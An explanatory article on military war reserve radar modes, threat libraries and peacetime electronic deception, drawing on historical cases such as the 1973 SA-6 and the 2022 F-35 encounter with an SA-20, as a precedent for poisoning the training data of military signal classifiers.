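# Secret and misleading radar signals as a precedent for poisoning military training data

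## What are war reserve modes, and how does a threat library recognise a radar?

War reserve modes are ways of operating a radar, radio or other military system that armed forces leave unused until war so that an enemy cannot study them beforehand. A mode may be a frequency band, a pulse pattern or a way of moving the beam. The practice is part of electronic warfare, the military contest over radio waves. Armed forces hold modes back because nearly all radars have to transmit to detect anything, and anyone with a suitable receiver can record the transmission. Rival forces record one another's radars for years and load the results into threat libraries, which are stored tables of signal measurements. Equipment on an aircraft or ship uses these tables to identify the radars it picks up.

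A force can spoil an enemy's threat library by withholding a real mode, never radiating it where the enemy might be recording, so that the library has a gap. It can also radiate signals that misrepresent how it would fight, so that the enemy records a false entry. A force has the same choice against newer recognition programs, which learn from collected signals or images instead of consulting a table. Radar is a natural precedent for these programs. In the textbook chapter *Electronic and Information Warfare*, Ross Anderson calls the struggle over the radio spectrum the first area of electronic security in which capable opponents spent a long period adapting attack and defence to each other.

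Library entries and the reserve modes themselves are generally not public, though definitions and procedures are. The Department of the Air Force's *Electromagnetic Warfare Integrated Reprogramming* (2021), an open US manual, explains how a recorded signal leads to a warning in a cockpit, but it refers readers to a joint policy marked Secret.

### What a radar signal reveals

A pulse radar sends a short burst of radio energy, called a pulse, waits for echoes, and then sends another. An aircraft in the beam receives the pulse directly, so its receiver can often detect the radar before the radar detects the aircraft. The receiver identifies the radar mainly from four measurements. The carrier frequency is the rate at which the radio wave oscillates inside each pulse. The pulse repetition interval is the time from the start of one pulse to the start of the next (engineers also use its inverse,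 the pulse repetition frequency). The pulse width is how long each pulse lasts. The scan pattern is the movement of the beam, which the receiver detects as a rise and fall in signal strength.

These values are clues because the radar's job constrains them. To measure a target's distance unambiguously, a radar must wait for the echo of one pulse before it sends the next. If the interval between pulses is *T* and the speed of light is *c*, the greatest distance it can measure this way is *cT*/2. To cover 100 miles, in Anderson's example, a radar has to allow for a round trip of 200 miles. That takes a little over a millisecond, which limits the radar to roughly 930 pulses a second. A radar that guides a weapon onto one nearby target can accept a shorter range in return for more frequent measurements. Search radars therefore tend to use lower carrier frequencies and pulse rates than tracking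 radars.

Pulse width affects how much detail a radar can resolve. A plain one-microsecond pulse is 300 metres long in the air, so the radar cannot separate two objects less than 150 metres apart in range unless it codes the pulse to let processing compress the echo. The scan pattern is often the most urgent clue, because a beam that stays on an aircraft probably means that somebody is aiming at it. A search radar with a rotating antenna sweeps across an aircraft every few seconds, whereas older fire-control radars traced a small circle around the target to keep the beam on it.

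The same physics limits how unusual a hidden mode can be. A long-range search radar must leave long gaps between pulses or find some other way to sort out late echoes, even when its operators want to mislead the enemy. Within those limits, operators can still vary the signal. Many radars shift each pulse by a random delay so that a jammer cannot anticipate the next one, and modern antennas steer their beams electronically, so operators can change the scan without altering the hardware. A library therefore often needs to store a range of values, because a single value would miss the signal. Transmitters also differ in small, unintended ways, such as the shape of the signal as they switch on, and analysts can sometimes use these differences to identify an individual radar.

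### From interception to a warning in the cockpit

Electronic intelligence (ELINT) is the collection of such signals. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Electromagnetic Spectrum Operations* (2020), a statement of US doctrine, defines it as technical and location intelligence from foreign transmissions other than communications, excluding radiation from nuclear explosions and radioactive sources. In practice, it mostly concerns radar.

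Suppose a patrol aircraft off a foreign coast records a radar signal with an unfamiliar pulse interval. In the US system, the first step after collection is for specialists to look for emissions whose measurements fall outside prescribed limits, which the Department of the Air Force calls flagging. They can compare the new values with the database of known radars, or run the signal through a software model of a particular warning receiver or jammer to see how the equipment would respond. A squadron in San Antonio, Texas, maintains automated tools for both methods.

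Analysts at an intelligence centre or the National Security Agency then assess whether the unfamiliar values are a true capability or mode of that radar. Besides intercepts, they can draw on imagery, captured or purchased equipment and published material. A misleading emission would have to pass this check, and it might, because the radar really can produce any signal it transmits. The measurements alone cannot show whether its crew would use that mode in a war.

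If the signal passes, its values go into a central database. The database holds friendly, neutral and commercial emitters as well as hostile ones, because a receiver that can identify only enemy radars will raise alarms over airliners and merchant ships. Updating libraries and countermeasures after a signal appears or changes is called reprogramming. A reprogramming centre uses the database to build a file for each type of equipment, tests it and sends it over a secure network to flying units.

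The Air Force calls this file mission data and keeps it separate from the program that runs the equipment. The program contains the procedures for receiving, identifying and jamming signals, while the file contains all the data about specific threats. So a receiver that works perfectly can still fail to identify a radar if data in the file is missing or wrong.

Antennas around the aircraft pick up pulses from many radars at once. The receiver sorts the pulses into separate streams, one for each radar, measures each stream and compares the measurements with the library. If it finds a match, a symbol appears on a round display at the radar's bearing, and a tone may sound in the pilot's headset. The match can also trigger a response, such as jamming or the release of decoys, so a wrong identification can lead to the wrong countermeasure as well as the wrong symbol.

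The table shows the comparison with invented values: three library entries, followed by three signals that an aircraft might intercept.

| | Carrier frequency (GHz) | Pulse repetition interval (µs) | Pulse width (µs) | Scan | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library: missile system's search radar | 2.9–3.1 | 1,900–2,100 | 5–7 | Sweep every 9–11 s | Search symbol |
| Library: missile system's tracking radar | 9.0–9.4 | 230–270 | 0.4–0.6 | Steady | Threat symbol and tone |
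| Library: ship's navigation radar | 9.3–9.5 | 900–1,100 | 0.2–0.5 | Sweep every 2–3 s | No alarm |
| Signal X | 9.35 | 250 | 0.5 | Steady | Matches tracking radar |
| Signal Y | 9.35 | 1,000 | 0.3 | Sweep every 2.5 s | Matches navigation radar |
| Signal Z | 9.7 | 310 | 0.8 | Steady | No match |

In this simple version, a signal matches an entry if every measurement falls within that entry's range. Signals X and Y have the same carrier frequency, which fits both the tracking radar and the navigation radar, but their pulse intervals and scans distinguish them. Signal Z fits the tracking radar's entry only in its steady beam, not in the other three measurements.

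The designer decides what the receiver does with a signal that matches no entry. It can show a symbol for an unknown radar at the right bearing, which tells the pilot where to look. It can pick the nearest entry and risk a false name. Or it can discard the signal as clutter, which keeps the display readable but may hide the one radar that matters. How equipment in service handles this case is rarely public. Widening the ranges in the library can also cause errors. To take in signal Z, the tracking entry would have to stretch from 9.0 to 9.7 gigahertz, which would cover the navigation radar's whole frequency band. With three entries, the pulse interval still distinguishes the two radars, but in a library of hundreds, such stretching soon makes entries overlap, and the pilot gets false alarms.

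Now suppose signal Z is the tracking radar's war reserve mode, so the library has no row for it. When a missile crew uses Z to take aim, the pilot sees an unknown symbol at best. The crew could instead transmit Z throughout its peacetime exercises and plan to fight in another mode. The enemy's analysts would then add a row for Z with correct measurements, but it would not help a pilot recognise the radar in combat.

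### The official definition

US doctrine uses the term "wartime reserve modes", or WARM, and applies it well beyond radar. The Joint Chiefs of Staff define these modes as characteristics and operating procedures of sensors, communications, navigation aids, threat recognition, weapons and countermeasures. A radio net could have a reserve way of hopping between frequencies, and a jammer could have a technique that its crews never use in exercises. Including threat recognition means that a force may also hide how its own warning equipment works.

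Reserve modes are defined by their effect on the enemy. They must help the side that uses them if they are "unknown to, or misunderstood by, opposing commanders before they are used", and the enemy must be able to exploit or neutralise them given advance knowledge. A mode can therefore lose its value without any change to the equipment if the enemy obtains one good recording of it. The word "misunderstood" extends the definition beyond withheld modes to those the enemy has seen but misinterpreted, whether or not anyone planted the error.

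The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Electronic Warfare* (2012), the doctrine that this publication replaced, put more emphasis on holding reserve modes back. It described them as deliberately kept for wartime or emergency use and "seldom, if ever, applied or intercepted" before then. This narrower definition is the closest to ordinary usage.

The official term goes back at least to the 1980s. An early edition of the US Air Force's *Air Force Instruction 10-703* cites a Joint Chiefs implementation plan for wartime reserve modes from October 1987 and a policy memorandum on them from July 1990. It also cites an October 1986 plan for coordinating reprogramming across the services. By October 1987, then, the American military had joint plans both for hiding its own signals and for reacting to signals that others had hidden. The practice may be older than these documents.

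### Why secrecy pays most against stored signatures

Some defences need little knowledge of a radar, so a new pulse pattern does little to surprise an enemy that uses them. The simplest warning receivers detect energy in a band that missile radars are known to use, and a reserve mode inside that band will still trigger them. Noise jamming floods a range of frequencies, so the jammer needs only a rough idea of the radar's frequency.

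More precise jamming methods require more detailed knowledge of the radar. Anderson describes inverse gain jamming, in which the jammer first maps how the strength of the radar's signal varies with the direction of its antenna. It then transmits the opposite pattern, so that the target seems to be in every direction at once. This works very well against older radars that circle their beam around the target. If the crew changes the way the beam moves, a jammer prepared for the old pattern is likely to fail, at least until it can map the new one. A library that selects countermeasures by the radar's name has the same weakness, and its owner loses more to an unknown mode when the prepared response is closely fitted to the known one.

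Even when a mode has been withheld, a receiver can take a bearing on a signal it cannot identify, and a missile in flight gives other signs of its approach. Withholding a mode also does nothing against an enemy who has obtained the radar itself. It helps most when the enemy identifies threats mainly by stored signatures and cannot correct them in time.

### From a written table to a learned classifier

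A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of several classes. A threat library with its matching rule does this too, but in machine learning "classifier" usually means a program that has learned its rule from examples, called training data. Here the training data are recordings of radar signals, each labelled with the type of radar. During training, a procedure adjusts the numbers inside the program a little at a time until its answers agree with most of the labels. Programs that recognise ships or vehicles in images are trained the same way on labelled pictures.

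A person chose each boundary in the written table, and other people can read it. An analyst who doubts the upper limit of 9.4 gigahertz can look up where it came from. A learned classifier's boundaries result from all the examples together and are spread over thousands or millions of numbers, so an engineer usually has to test the program to find out where they lie.

The two also differ in how they handle new inputs. Many classifiers give each class a score and convert the scores into shares that add up to one. For signal Z, such a program might return 90 per cent for the tracking radar, 8 for the navigation radar and 2 for the search radar. That answer would be correct, and the table could not give it. The program would have based it on the steady beam and the fairly short interval. But it would also divide 100 per cent among the same three classes for a weather radar that resembled none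 of its examples, unless its designers had built in a "none of these" option.

Data poisoning means deliberately altering or supplying training data so that the resulting model makes errors. The attacker often has to tamper with files or post material online for a developer to collect. But a military that trains on intercepted signals gets many of its examples directly from the enemy's transmitters, so the enemy can influence the data without breaking into anything. False data is also harder to correct in a trained model than in a table, where an analyst can delete the false row. False examples may already have shifted the model's boundaries between several classes, and the usual remedy is to find them, remove them and train the model again.

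## Has keeping radar modes secret worked in war?

Air forces have several times met radars that their equipment could not identify or jam, and some lost many aircraft. It is harder to show that a hidden signal caused the losses. An aircraft may be unable to counter a radar because the enemy kept one of its modes secret, because the whole radar is new, or because the aircraft's own air force never bought a suitable jammer. Poor tactics and large numbers of missiles also cause losses. The 1973 Arab-Israeli war is a good case for separating these causes because investigators counted the losses in detail.

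### A missile that Israel could not jam

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973 under cover of Soviet-made air defences. Israeli pilots already knew two of the missile systems, the SA-2 and SA-3, from fighting along the Suez Canal in 1969 and 1970, and they had American equipment to jam them. The SA-6 was new to them. According to the CIA's *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (1975), Egypt and Syria acquired 25 battalions of this mobile system in 1972 and 1973. The Egyptian units were based around airfields about 45 nautical miles west of the canal before they moved to within five miles of it.

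Israel had no electronic countermeasures against the SA-6. USAF Test Pilot School's *Electronic Combat Systems* (1989), a training text built around a 1987 Air Force pamphlet, explains that the missile's radars operated in a part of the spectrum that the Soviets had never used before. A jammer built for other bands cannot transmit in a new one, even if its threat library includes the radar, so engineers may have to change the equipment as well as the library.

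Israeli crews tried to compensate by flying below the radar's coverage, but this exposed them to fire from the ZSU-23-4, an armoured vehicle with four radar-directed guns.

The worst day was 7 October. Israel lost seven Phantoms in 187 sorties (a sortie is one flight by one aircraft) and ten Skyhawks in 278, according to Doyle (2019), in *The Yom Kippur War and the Shaping of the USAF*. At dawn that day, an Israeli infantry commander on the Golan Heights called for air support and watched Syrian missiles shoot down all four Skyhawks that came. He stopped asking for air support after missiles hit two more from the next group.

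The CIA counted 109 Israeli aircraft lost in the whole war, including some non-combat types. Ground defences accounted for 81. The SA-2, SA-3 and SA-6 together shot down 40, and guns shot down 31. Even if the SA-6 had shot down all 40, it would have directly caused 37 per cent of the losses. Doyle gives similar proportions from an American team that went to Israel after the war. The team attributed 38 of the 85 lost Phantoms and Skyhawks to missiles alone and could not explain another 18.

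Some of the losses to guns may have resulted indirectly from the missing countermeasures. Israeli combat reports suggested that many of the aircraft hit by guns were flying low to avoid radar-guided missiles. An effective jammer for the SA-6 might have let some of those crews stay high, but these totals don't show how many.

### Missing data, tactics and density

Loss rates are more useful than totals here because Israel faced the same types of radar throughout the war while other conditions changed. The CIA calculated the rates below, and the smaller sortie figures were derived by arithmetic. The agency had to estimate how Israel divided its air patrols between the two fronts, and it warned readers to treat the details as illustrative.

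| Front and period | Israeli aircraft lost | Sorties | Losses per 100 sorties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian, 6–9 October | 32 | 1,897 | 1.69 |
| Egyptian, 10–24 October | 19 | about 6,500 | 0.29 |
| Egyptian, whole war | 51 | about 8,400 | 0.61 |
| Syrian, whole war | 51 | about 2,800 | 1.80 |

In the first four days, Israeli pilots tried to destroy the Egyptian bridges across the canal. Egypt had expected this and placed heavy defences within range of the bridges. On 10 October Israel stopped attacking them, and its loss rate on that front fell by about five-sixths. President Nixon did not order the American airlift to Israel until 13 October, so new American equipment cannot explain why the decline began. Later, Israeli tanks crossed the canal and overran missile sites, which gave the air force more freedom.

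Nothing comparable happened to the defences on the Syrian front. By the end of 13 October, Israel had flown just over 84 per cent of its strike sorties there and suffered just over 84 per cent of its losses there, so the loss rate per sortie hardly changed afterwards. If better warning equipment or new jammers had removed much of the danger, the rate should have fallen in Syria too. Israel lost only eight aircraft there after that date, so the comparison is rough. But Doyle reports a similar contrast on 17 October, when Israel flew 155 Skyhawk sorties against Egypt without a loss and lost two Skyhawks in nine sorties against Syria.

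The difference between the two fronts is harder to interpret. The CIA attributed Syria's higher success rate mainly to the ground battle. Syrian tanks were threatening to break through close to Israeli towns, so the Israeli air force accepted risks that it could avoid in the Sinai. Syria's defences also covered about half the area that Egypt's did. The agency ruled out equipment as an explanation because both countries used the same types of weapon, but its own counts make that less certain. SA-6 units made up 15 of Syria's roughly 37 missile battalions, but only 10 of Egypt's roughly 130. Syria therefore relied much more on the missile that Israel could not jam, which may explain part of the difference.

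Israeli crews would still have faced a serious problem even if they had known everything about the SA-6. Along the canal, Egypt had about 30 SA-2, 20 SA-3 and 10 SA-6 firing units, with more than 2,000 guns among them. Their radars used many different bands, and no fighter could carry enough equipment to jam them all, even if its crew could identify every one.

The surprise attack also forced Israel to support its ground troops before attacking the missile sites, the reverse of its doctrine. On 7 October, commanders broke off Operation Tagar, against the Egyptian defences, after its opening phase because they needed the aircraft in the north. In Operation Dugman, against the Syrian missiles, Israel destroyed one battery but lost six Phantoms, and ten more were heavily damaged. The planners had no current positions for the mobile SA-6s, and the helicopters that should have provided electronic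 support were still in the south. For that attack, the location of the launchers mattered as much as their signals. Doyle also cites a US Department of Defense report of December 1974, which found that Israel had not trained its personnel to use its American jamming equipment.

The CIA concluded that the Arab air defences achieved their main aim by disrupting attacks rather than by shooting down aircraft. Israeli pilots could cope with the Egyptian defences above 10,000 feet, where they were out of effective range of the guns, their countermeasures worked well enough against the SA-2 and SA-3, and they had time to dodge an SA-6. But their bombing was much less accurate from that height, and they almost entirely gave up strafing and napalm, which require a long, low approach. Egyptian convoys backed up at the approaches to the bridges often escaped attack. The CIA also concluded that electronic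 warfare made no major difference to the outcome of the war, despite the attention the SA-6 received.

### How long Israel took to recover

Some of the remedies, such as flying higher or choosing other targets, required no knowledge of the signal. Army Aviation's *Arab Ace in the Recent 20 Day War*, a trade-press item based on a review from December 1973, also describes helicopter crews who watched for missile launches and warned the attacking aircraft.

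Technical repairs are harder to date. The USAF Test Pilot School says only that Israel adjusted its electronic equipment and sought jamming pods and chaff dispensers from the United States. (Chaff is a cloud of metal strips that produces false radar echoes.) A post on SimHQ, a flight-simulation site, claims that by the third day technicians had modified Israeli warning receivers to detect an SA-6 launch, but it is weak evidence because it gives no source. If it is right, technicians modified the receivers at about the time Israel abandoned the bridges, and we cannot separate the two effects using the Egyptian loss figures.

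Israel's longer-term recovery is clearer. In June 1982 it attacked Syrian air defences in Lebanon's Bekaa Valley. Its forces used receivers to help locate the missile sites and measure how the radars were operating, then jammed the radars and fired missiles that home on radar transmissions. Doyle describes the result as near-total control of the air. Israel had nine years to prepare for the battle, so it is weak evidence of how quickly an air force can recover in the middle of a war.

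The SA-6 was also a whole new system in a new band, not a war reserve mode in the ordinary sense. The effect on an unprepared pilot is similar, but a new system gives the enemy much more to learn. When a familiar radar changes mode, the enemy may still know where it is usually placed, how far its missiles reach and which band it uses. The 1973 losses therefore probably overstate what a reserve mode alone would have achieved against the same air force.

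### Known radars and unready equipment

An air force can also know a radar's signal and still have nothing to use against it, as happened to the United States with the SA-2 missile. Intelligence reported in the summer of 1959 that the Soviet Union was deploying the SA-2 rapidly. On 24 July 1965, one shot down a US Air Force Phantom over North Vietnam, the service's first loss to the system there.

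At that time, according to the USAF Test Pilot School, only one type of US Air Force aircraft in Southeast Asia, the EB-66C, could jam radar. The Air Force had focused most of its jamming effort on bombers and, once the SA-2 appeared, had relied on flying below its reach. In the first months, the SA-2 brought down one aircraft for every 12 missiles fired. The services set up emergency task groups, the Navy transferred 50 jammers to the Air Force, and specialised aircraft began to hunt the missile radars. The main failure was in procurement, though an analyst who saw only the early losses might easily suspect a secret signal.

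Three years before that first loss, the United States had come close to fighting a version of the SA-2 that it really was unprepared for. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, electronic reconnaissance showed that the batteries in Cuba used a guidance radar called Fan Song E, rather than the older Fan Song B that other Soviet allies had. The Air Force and Navy both had plans to attack at once, but neither the B-52 bombers nor the Navy's carrier aircraft had countermeasures for the new radar. Within a week the Air Force approved a programme to equip the B-52 with them.

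This case resembles a reserve mode more closely than the SA-6 does, because the Americans knew the missile and were unfamiliar only with this variant of its radar. The Soviet crews lost the surprise by transmitting before any fighting began. But the jammer programme had only been approved, and bombers attacking that week would still have faced the radar without jammers. The crisis ended without an attack, so nobody learned how much the missing jammers would have mattered.

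In the Falklands War of 1982, Britain faced unfamiliar weapons made by an ally. It had designed its countermeasures for the weapons of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, and they were only partly effective against Argentina's Western-made ones. British warning receivers failed to detect the launch of French-built Exocet and Roland missiles. Argentina fired seven Exocets, which led to the loss of two ships. The USAF Test Pilot School blames a lack of modern radar and electronic warfare equipment, and Britain also had no airborne radar to give early warning. France had not hidden these weapons from Britain to help Argentina, so the case shows that a threat library can be incomplete simply because its owners prepared for a different enemy.

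### The F-35 and the SA-20

The 2022 case comes closer to the official definition of a reserve mode. Twelve F-35A fighters from Hill Air Force Base in Utah reached Spangdahlem in Germany on 16 February, eight days before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. According to the Air Force Reserve Command, six of them moved forward to the Baltic and Black Sea regions on the day of the invasion. They did not enter Ukraine. Their job was to identify and locate missile systems and aircraft for NATO by collecting their signals.

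A year later, Defense News (2023) published an interview with Colonel Craig Andrle, the commander of the 388th Fighter Wing. He described looking at an SA-20, NATO's name for a version of the S-300 air-defence missile system. Intelligence had reported an SA-20 at that position, and Andrle knew what it was, but the aircraft did not identify it. He said the system was operating "potentially, in a war reserve mode that we haven't seen before".

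The aircraft detected the signal and flagged the object for specialists, who updated the data and loaded it back into the jet. NATO aircraft could then identify the system and locate it. The signal was a real counterpart to signal Z in the earlier example. Analysts needed intelligence to connect the new measurements to the SA-20, because the library lacked that link and even a good recording would have left the radar unidentified.

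Defense News did not report how long the update took. The squadron returned to Utah in early May, so if the specialists finished during the deployment, they needed less than three months, and perhaps only hours. The United States maintains a reprogramming system for this purpose, but that does not show how fast it worked here. There was no reported harm, since nobody fired at the aircraft and the crews already knew what the object was.

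Andrle was well placed to know that his jets had failed to identify a radar, and he had little reason to invent the failure. He stated it plainly and hedged only its cause, but other causes would have produced the same failure. The library's range for the SA-20 might have been too narrow, the radar might have had a new component, or its crew might have chosen an ordinary setting that NATO had rarely recorded. "We" could also mean either his wing or all of American intelligence, and a mode new to the wing might have been familiar to analysts elsewhere.

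He also told the story in the present tense, as an illustration, and gave no date or place. The wing had observed missile systems in both Ukraine and Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania. A radar crew in Kaliningrad would have had a reason to use a reserve mode if it feared the war would spread, but an equally good reason to save it, since NATO aircraft were listening nearby and NATO was not yet fighting.

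Lockheed Martin's *USAF F35s defend NATO* is the manufacturer's reprint of the same interview, so it does not independently confirm Andrle's account. The episode is good evidence that an advanced aircraft can fail to recognise a known missile system's signal, but much weaker evidence that Russia used a reserve mode.

### How large the advantage is

These cases don't show precisely how much a hidden mode is worth, but they suggest that the advantage is greatest at the start of a war. On the Egyptian front in 1973, Israel suffered 32 of its 51 losses in the first four days. An advantage of a few days can matter a great deal in a 19-day war, even if the enemy solves the problem before the war ends. In a longer war, the same surprise would have to produce gains that last after the enemy discovers the mode, such as a captured bridgehead or the destruction of aircraft that the enemy cannot replace.

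How long a secret signal's advantage lasts depends on what the defender has to change. In 2022, specialists could add the new data to an F-35 that had already detected the signal. In 1973, Israel had no countermeasures for the band it needed to jam, and a data update could not provide them. A reserve mode within a familiar band should usually be closer to the F-35 case, provided that the defender's receiver can measure the signal, its jammer can produce a suitable response, and the defender survives the first encounter and gets the recording home.

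Secrecy makes any estimate of how well reserve modes have worked less reliable, and can bias it in either direction. Successes may go unreported because the force that used the mode has reason to save it for another use, and its victim has reason to conceal which signals its receivers missed. But a mode that the enemy had already recorded might produce no surprise, and its owner would be unlikely to publicise the failure. Andrle's account became public as part of a favourable story about the F-35, in which the aircraft found a gap and the Air Force filled it. An unsolved problem would have been less likely to come up in an interview.

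Early reports can also exaggerate losses. Army Aviation repeated a Dutch UN observer's claim that the SA-6 had shot down 30 Israeli aircraft over Syria in one day. The CIA later counted 51 losses on that front from all causes in the entire war. Even careful accounts disagree about the later fighting. Doyle counts four aircraft lost in 2,261 strike sorties over the Sinai zone from 16 October to the end of the war, whereas the CIA counted six losses on 18 October alone.

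The CIA released its study only in 2012, with passages removed. Another American team went to Israel soon after the ceasefire, partly under orders to examine how well countermeasures had worked against the SA-3, SA-6 and SA-7. Its report might help separate the effect of the missing signal data from everything else that went wrong, but it was still unavailable when Doyle wrote his history.

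## Have militaries sent out misleading radar signals in peacetime?

Armed forces have sent out misleading signals in peacetime, but most documented cases concern the location of ships and units. There is much less evidence that a force has transmitted a false radar mode so that its enemy would store the wrong measurements and rely on them in a later war. Forces have had the means and the motive to do this, but the open literature contains no confirmed case.

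It would be hard to prove that a military deliberately sent misleading radar signals in peacetime, because ordinary training can have the same effect. A crew that saves one radar mode for war must train in another, and the enemy will record the training mode and put it in a threat library. That entry will be unrepresentative even if nobody meant to mislead. To prove intent, a historian would need an order, equipment built for the purpose, or a participant's testimony, and would also need evidence from the enemy's side to show that the deception worked.

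### Three kinds of electronic deception

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine for Electronic Warfare* (2000) distinguishes three types of electromagnetic deception and defines the term as radiating, reflecting, altering or suppressing energy with the intent to give the enemy misleading information. Silence and passive reflectors can therefore count as deception, as well as false transmissions.

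Manipulative deception, the most direct way to corrupt a threat library, changes a force's own telltale signals to remove clues or make them misleading. A missile crew that exercised with signal Z but planned to fight in another mode, as in the earlier example, would be using it.

Simulative deception imitates real or invented friendly units or capabilities. A few operators can produce the type and volume of radio traffic that a large unit would, so that the enemy counts a unit that isn't there.

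Imitative deception sends the enemy signals that resemble the enemy's own. Japanese kamikaze pilots did this in the Second World War by faking the identification signals of Allied aircraft, according to *Maritime Deception and Concealment* (Solomon, 2013), a study of naval deception by a former US Navy officer. Imitating an enemy's radio messages is very difficult because the deceiver has to know the enemy's procedures, security checks and even the habits of individual operators. This type of deception has the least to do with threat libraries, since it exploits the enemy's own channels and does not change the record of the deceiver's radars.

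The US Army has taught its signal officers to use radars in manipulative deception. By deploying various types of radar, they can make enemy analysts misjudge the positions of airfields, air defence batteries and field artillery. The signals can be genuine, so an analyst who looks up an intercepted air defence radar signal will identify the radar correctly, but wrongly conclude that there is a battery beside it. This deception therefore works best when the enemy's library of radar signals is accurate.

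The same training covers simulative deception with equipment, such as switching on a new or different system to suggest to the enemy that new weapons or types of unit have become available. This is closer to planting a false entry, because analysts may open a file on a capability that does not exist. But these instructions are for misleading an enemy about a battlefield, and they don't show that anyone followed them in peacetime.

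### Uncertain, or certain and wrong

Deceptions also differ in the state of mind they produce. Donald Daniel and Katherine Herbig, two scholars of military deception, distinguished two types. *Thinking Through Deception on the Electromagnetic Spectrum* (Posey and Zesinger, 2025) applies their distinction to radar and radio. Ambiguity-increasing deception gives the enemy too many plausible possibilities. Its expected effects, according to a US Army manual quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Military Deception*, include late decisions, paralysis and troops sent far from where they are needed. Misleading deception reduces ambiguity and leaves the enemy "very certain and very wrong".

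A radar mode withheld in peacetime mainly increases ambiguity, because the pilot has to decide whether an unknown symbol on the warning display matters. A false mode is meant to make analysts believe they have recorded how the radar will operate in war, and engineers may then design a jamming technique to counter that mode.

The match is imperfect, though. Analysts who don't know that a mode is missing may be certain that their library is complete, and a receiver that always picks the nearest entry hides the gap from the pilot. A false mode can also increase ambiguity, because enemy analysts who discover that one recorded mode was a plant have reason to doubt the genuine ones.

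A false mode is also of little use unless the real one stays hidden. If the enemy has recorded both, it can identify both using its library, and the false one has only added clutter to its files. The false signal therefore has to achieve something that hiding the real mode would not achieve alone. It might persuade the enemy to stop looking for other modes, or to spend money on the wrong countermeasure. Posey and Zesinger cite Magruder's principle that it is much easier to deceive people by reinforcing what they already believe. A planted mode would be most convincing if it looked like a sensible choice for that radar and fitted what the analysts already thought about it.

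Operation Bolo, an American ambush over North Vietnam in 1967, shows how effective a false signature can be in combat. North Vietnam's MiG-21 fighters had been attacking the F-105, a less agile American fighter-bomber. Colonel Robin Olds sent F-4 Phantoms in place of the F-105s. The Phantom crews copied the F-105 pilots' radio chatter and procedures, and their planes carried the same jamming pods. The MiG pilots came up to attack and lost seven aircraft without shooting down a Phantom.

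Bolo depended on North Vietnam having learned the F-105's signature correctly. Olds exploited that knowledge for one operation and did nothing beforehand to corrupt it. The best-documented Cold War deceptions at sea worked the same way.

### Hiding and imitating fleets

The Soviet Union built a network of ships, aircraft, shore stations and satellites to find American warships and aim long-range missiles at them. The US Navy's basic response was emission control, which means limiting radio, radar and sound so that the enemy has little to detect. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Angevine, 2011) describes experiments between 1956 and 1972 in which the navy spread its ships over a wide area and strictly limited their communications. According to Solomon, the aircraft or ships that kept their sensors on in a 1957 trial were badly positioned and gave the quiet force away.

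Some Soviet satellites carried radar, and the navy tracked them and warned its ships when one was due. These radars had poor sensitivity, so an aircraft carrier could turn to reflect as little energy as possible towards the satellite as it passed. Other satellites listened for transmissions, and the navy scheduled stricter silence for their passes. These measures withheld information, temporarily denying the Soviet Union the ships' current positions.

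The navy also sent out false signals. In the 1970s and 1980s it had the Integrated Cover and Deception System, housed in a trailer that a crew could temporarily install on a warship's flight deck. The first version let the ship imitate an aircraft carrier's characteristic radios and radars. The second added a generator of false radar targets to deceive Soviet aircraft and radar satellites, and a device that simulated a carrier's machinery noise to deceive Soviet submarines. With real escorts around it, such a ship could draw attention away from a carrier that was keeping silent somewhere else.

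This is strong evidence that a navy built equipment to radiate false signals, including radar signals. The deception concerned a carrier's location. The trailer would have been useless if Soviet analysts couldn't recognize a carrier's signals, so the Americans had an interest in leaving the Soviet record of those signals correct. A Soviet analyst might trust carrier signals less after discovering the trick, but that would have been a side effect.

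Solomon argues that deception and concealment forced Soviet commanders to rely on scouts within visual range to confirm their targets throughout the Cold War. He was making the case for more naval deception and drew mainly on American accounts. He also acknowledged that only declassified archives would show how each side had seen the American exercises of the early 1980s. In his account of the 1973 war, deception clearly failed. President Nixon's orders kept the US Sixth Fleet close to the fighting in the confined eastern Mediterranean. Soviet ships there stayed within sight of the most important American vessels and reported their positions, so false radar signals could do little to mislead the Soviets about where those vessels were.

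An older case took place in peacetime, though it involved radio instead of radar. In November and December 1941, before Japan and the United States were at war, a Japanese carrier force sailed towards Pearl Harbor without transmitting on high-frequency radio. Stations in Japan kept broadcasting to the ships on the same schedule and frequencies as during recent exercises in home waters, while transmitters in Japanese ports imitated the absent ships. Other units used several call signs, or none. American analysts concluded that the carriers were still near Japan.

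The Japanese both withheld signals and sent false ones, and the combination was misleading in Daniel and Herbig's sense. After watching the Japanese fleet for decades, American officers already expected it to wait in home waters, and the false traffic confirmed that expectation. But the deception only had to last until the attack, and it didn't give the Americans false information about how Japanese radios worked.

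Exercises can leave a more lasting false impression, because foreign observers use them to work out how a force will fight. Solomon thinks the US Navy probably designed some of its exercises in the early 1980s partly to shape Soviet expectations of American doctrine and priorities, and he recommends the practice. If a navy always moves a certain type of ship forward at the start of an exercise, then in a real war it can send decoys that fit the pattern. This could mislead an enemy about the navy's plans for years, but the measurements in the enemy's threat library could all still be right.

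### Spoiling the record of a signature

Only a few public cases concern a lasting record of what a system looks or sounds like, and none involves a radar transmitting a false signal. The best known involves stealth aircraft, whose shape and materials reduce the echo they return. Engineers describe the strength of that echo by the aircraft's radar cross section, which is roughly how large it appears on radar. An enemy who measured a stealth aircraft's true cross section from many angles could learn which radars had the best chance of finding it.

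American F-35s often fly with four small reflectors, two above the rear fuselage and two below. The reflectors, sometimes called Luneburg lenses, focus an incoming radar wave and send it back towards its source, so the aircraft appears much larger than it is. The Aviationist's *U.S. F-35s Have Flown Patrols Over Eastern Europe Without Radar Reflectors* (2022) says they exaggerate the aircraft's cross section and prevent an enemy from collecting details of the real one. The journalist David Cenciotti, who wrote the article, cites no official statement of that purpose, but he does describe a motive. Russia could use its radars in Syria to watch Israeli F-35s take off, and it had reportedly used such observations to study the American F-22.

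The reflectors also have a routine purpose. Bill Gigliotti, a test pilot for the F-35's manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, told Air & Space Forces Magazine's *On Your Radar* that they let air traffic controllers see the aircraft in civil airspace. The F-22 has a similar device, and the older F-117 had one too. Crews remove the reflectors when they want the aircraft to be stealthy.

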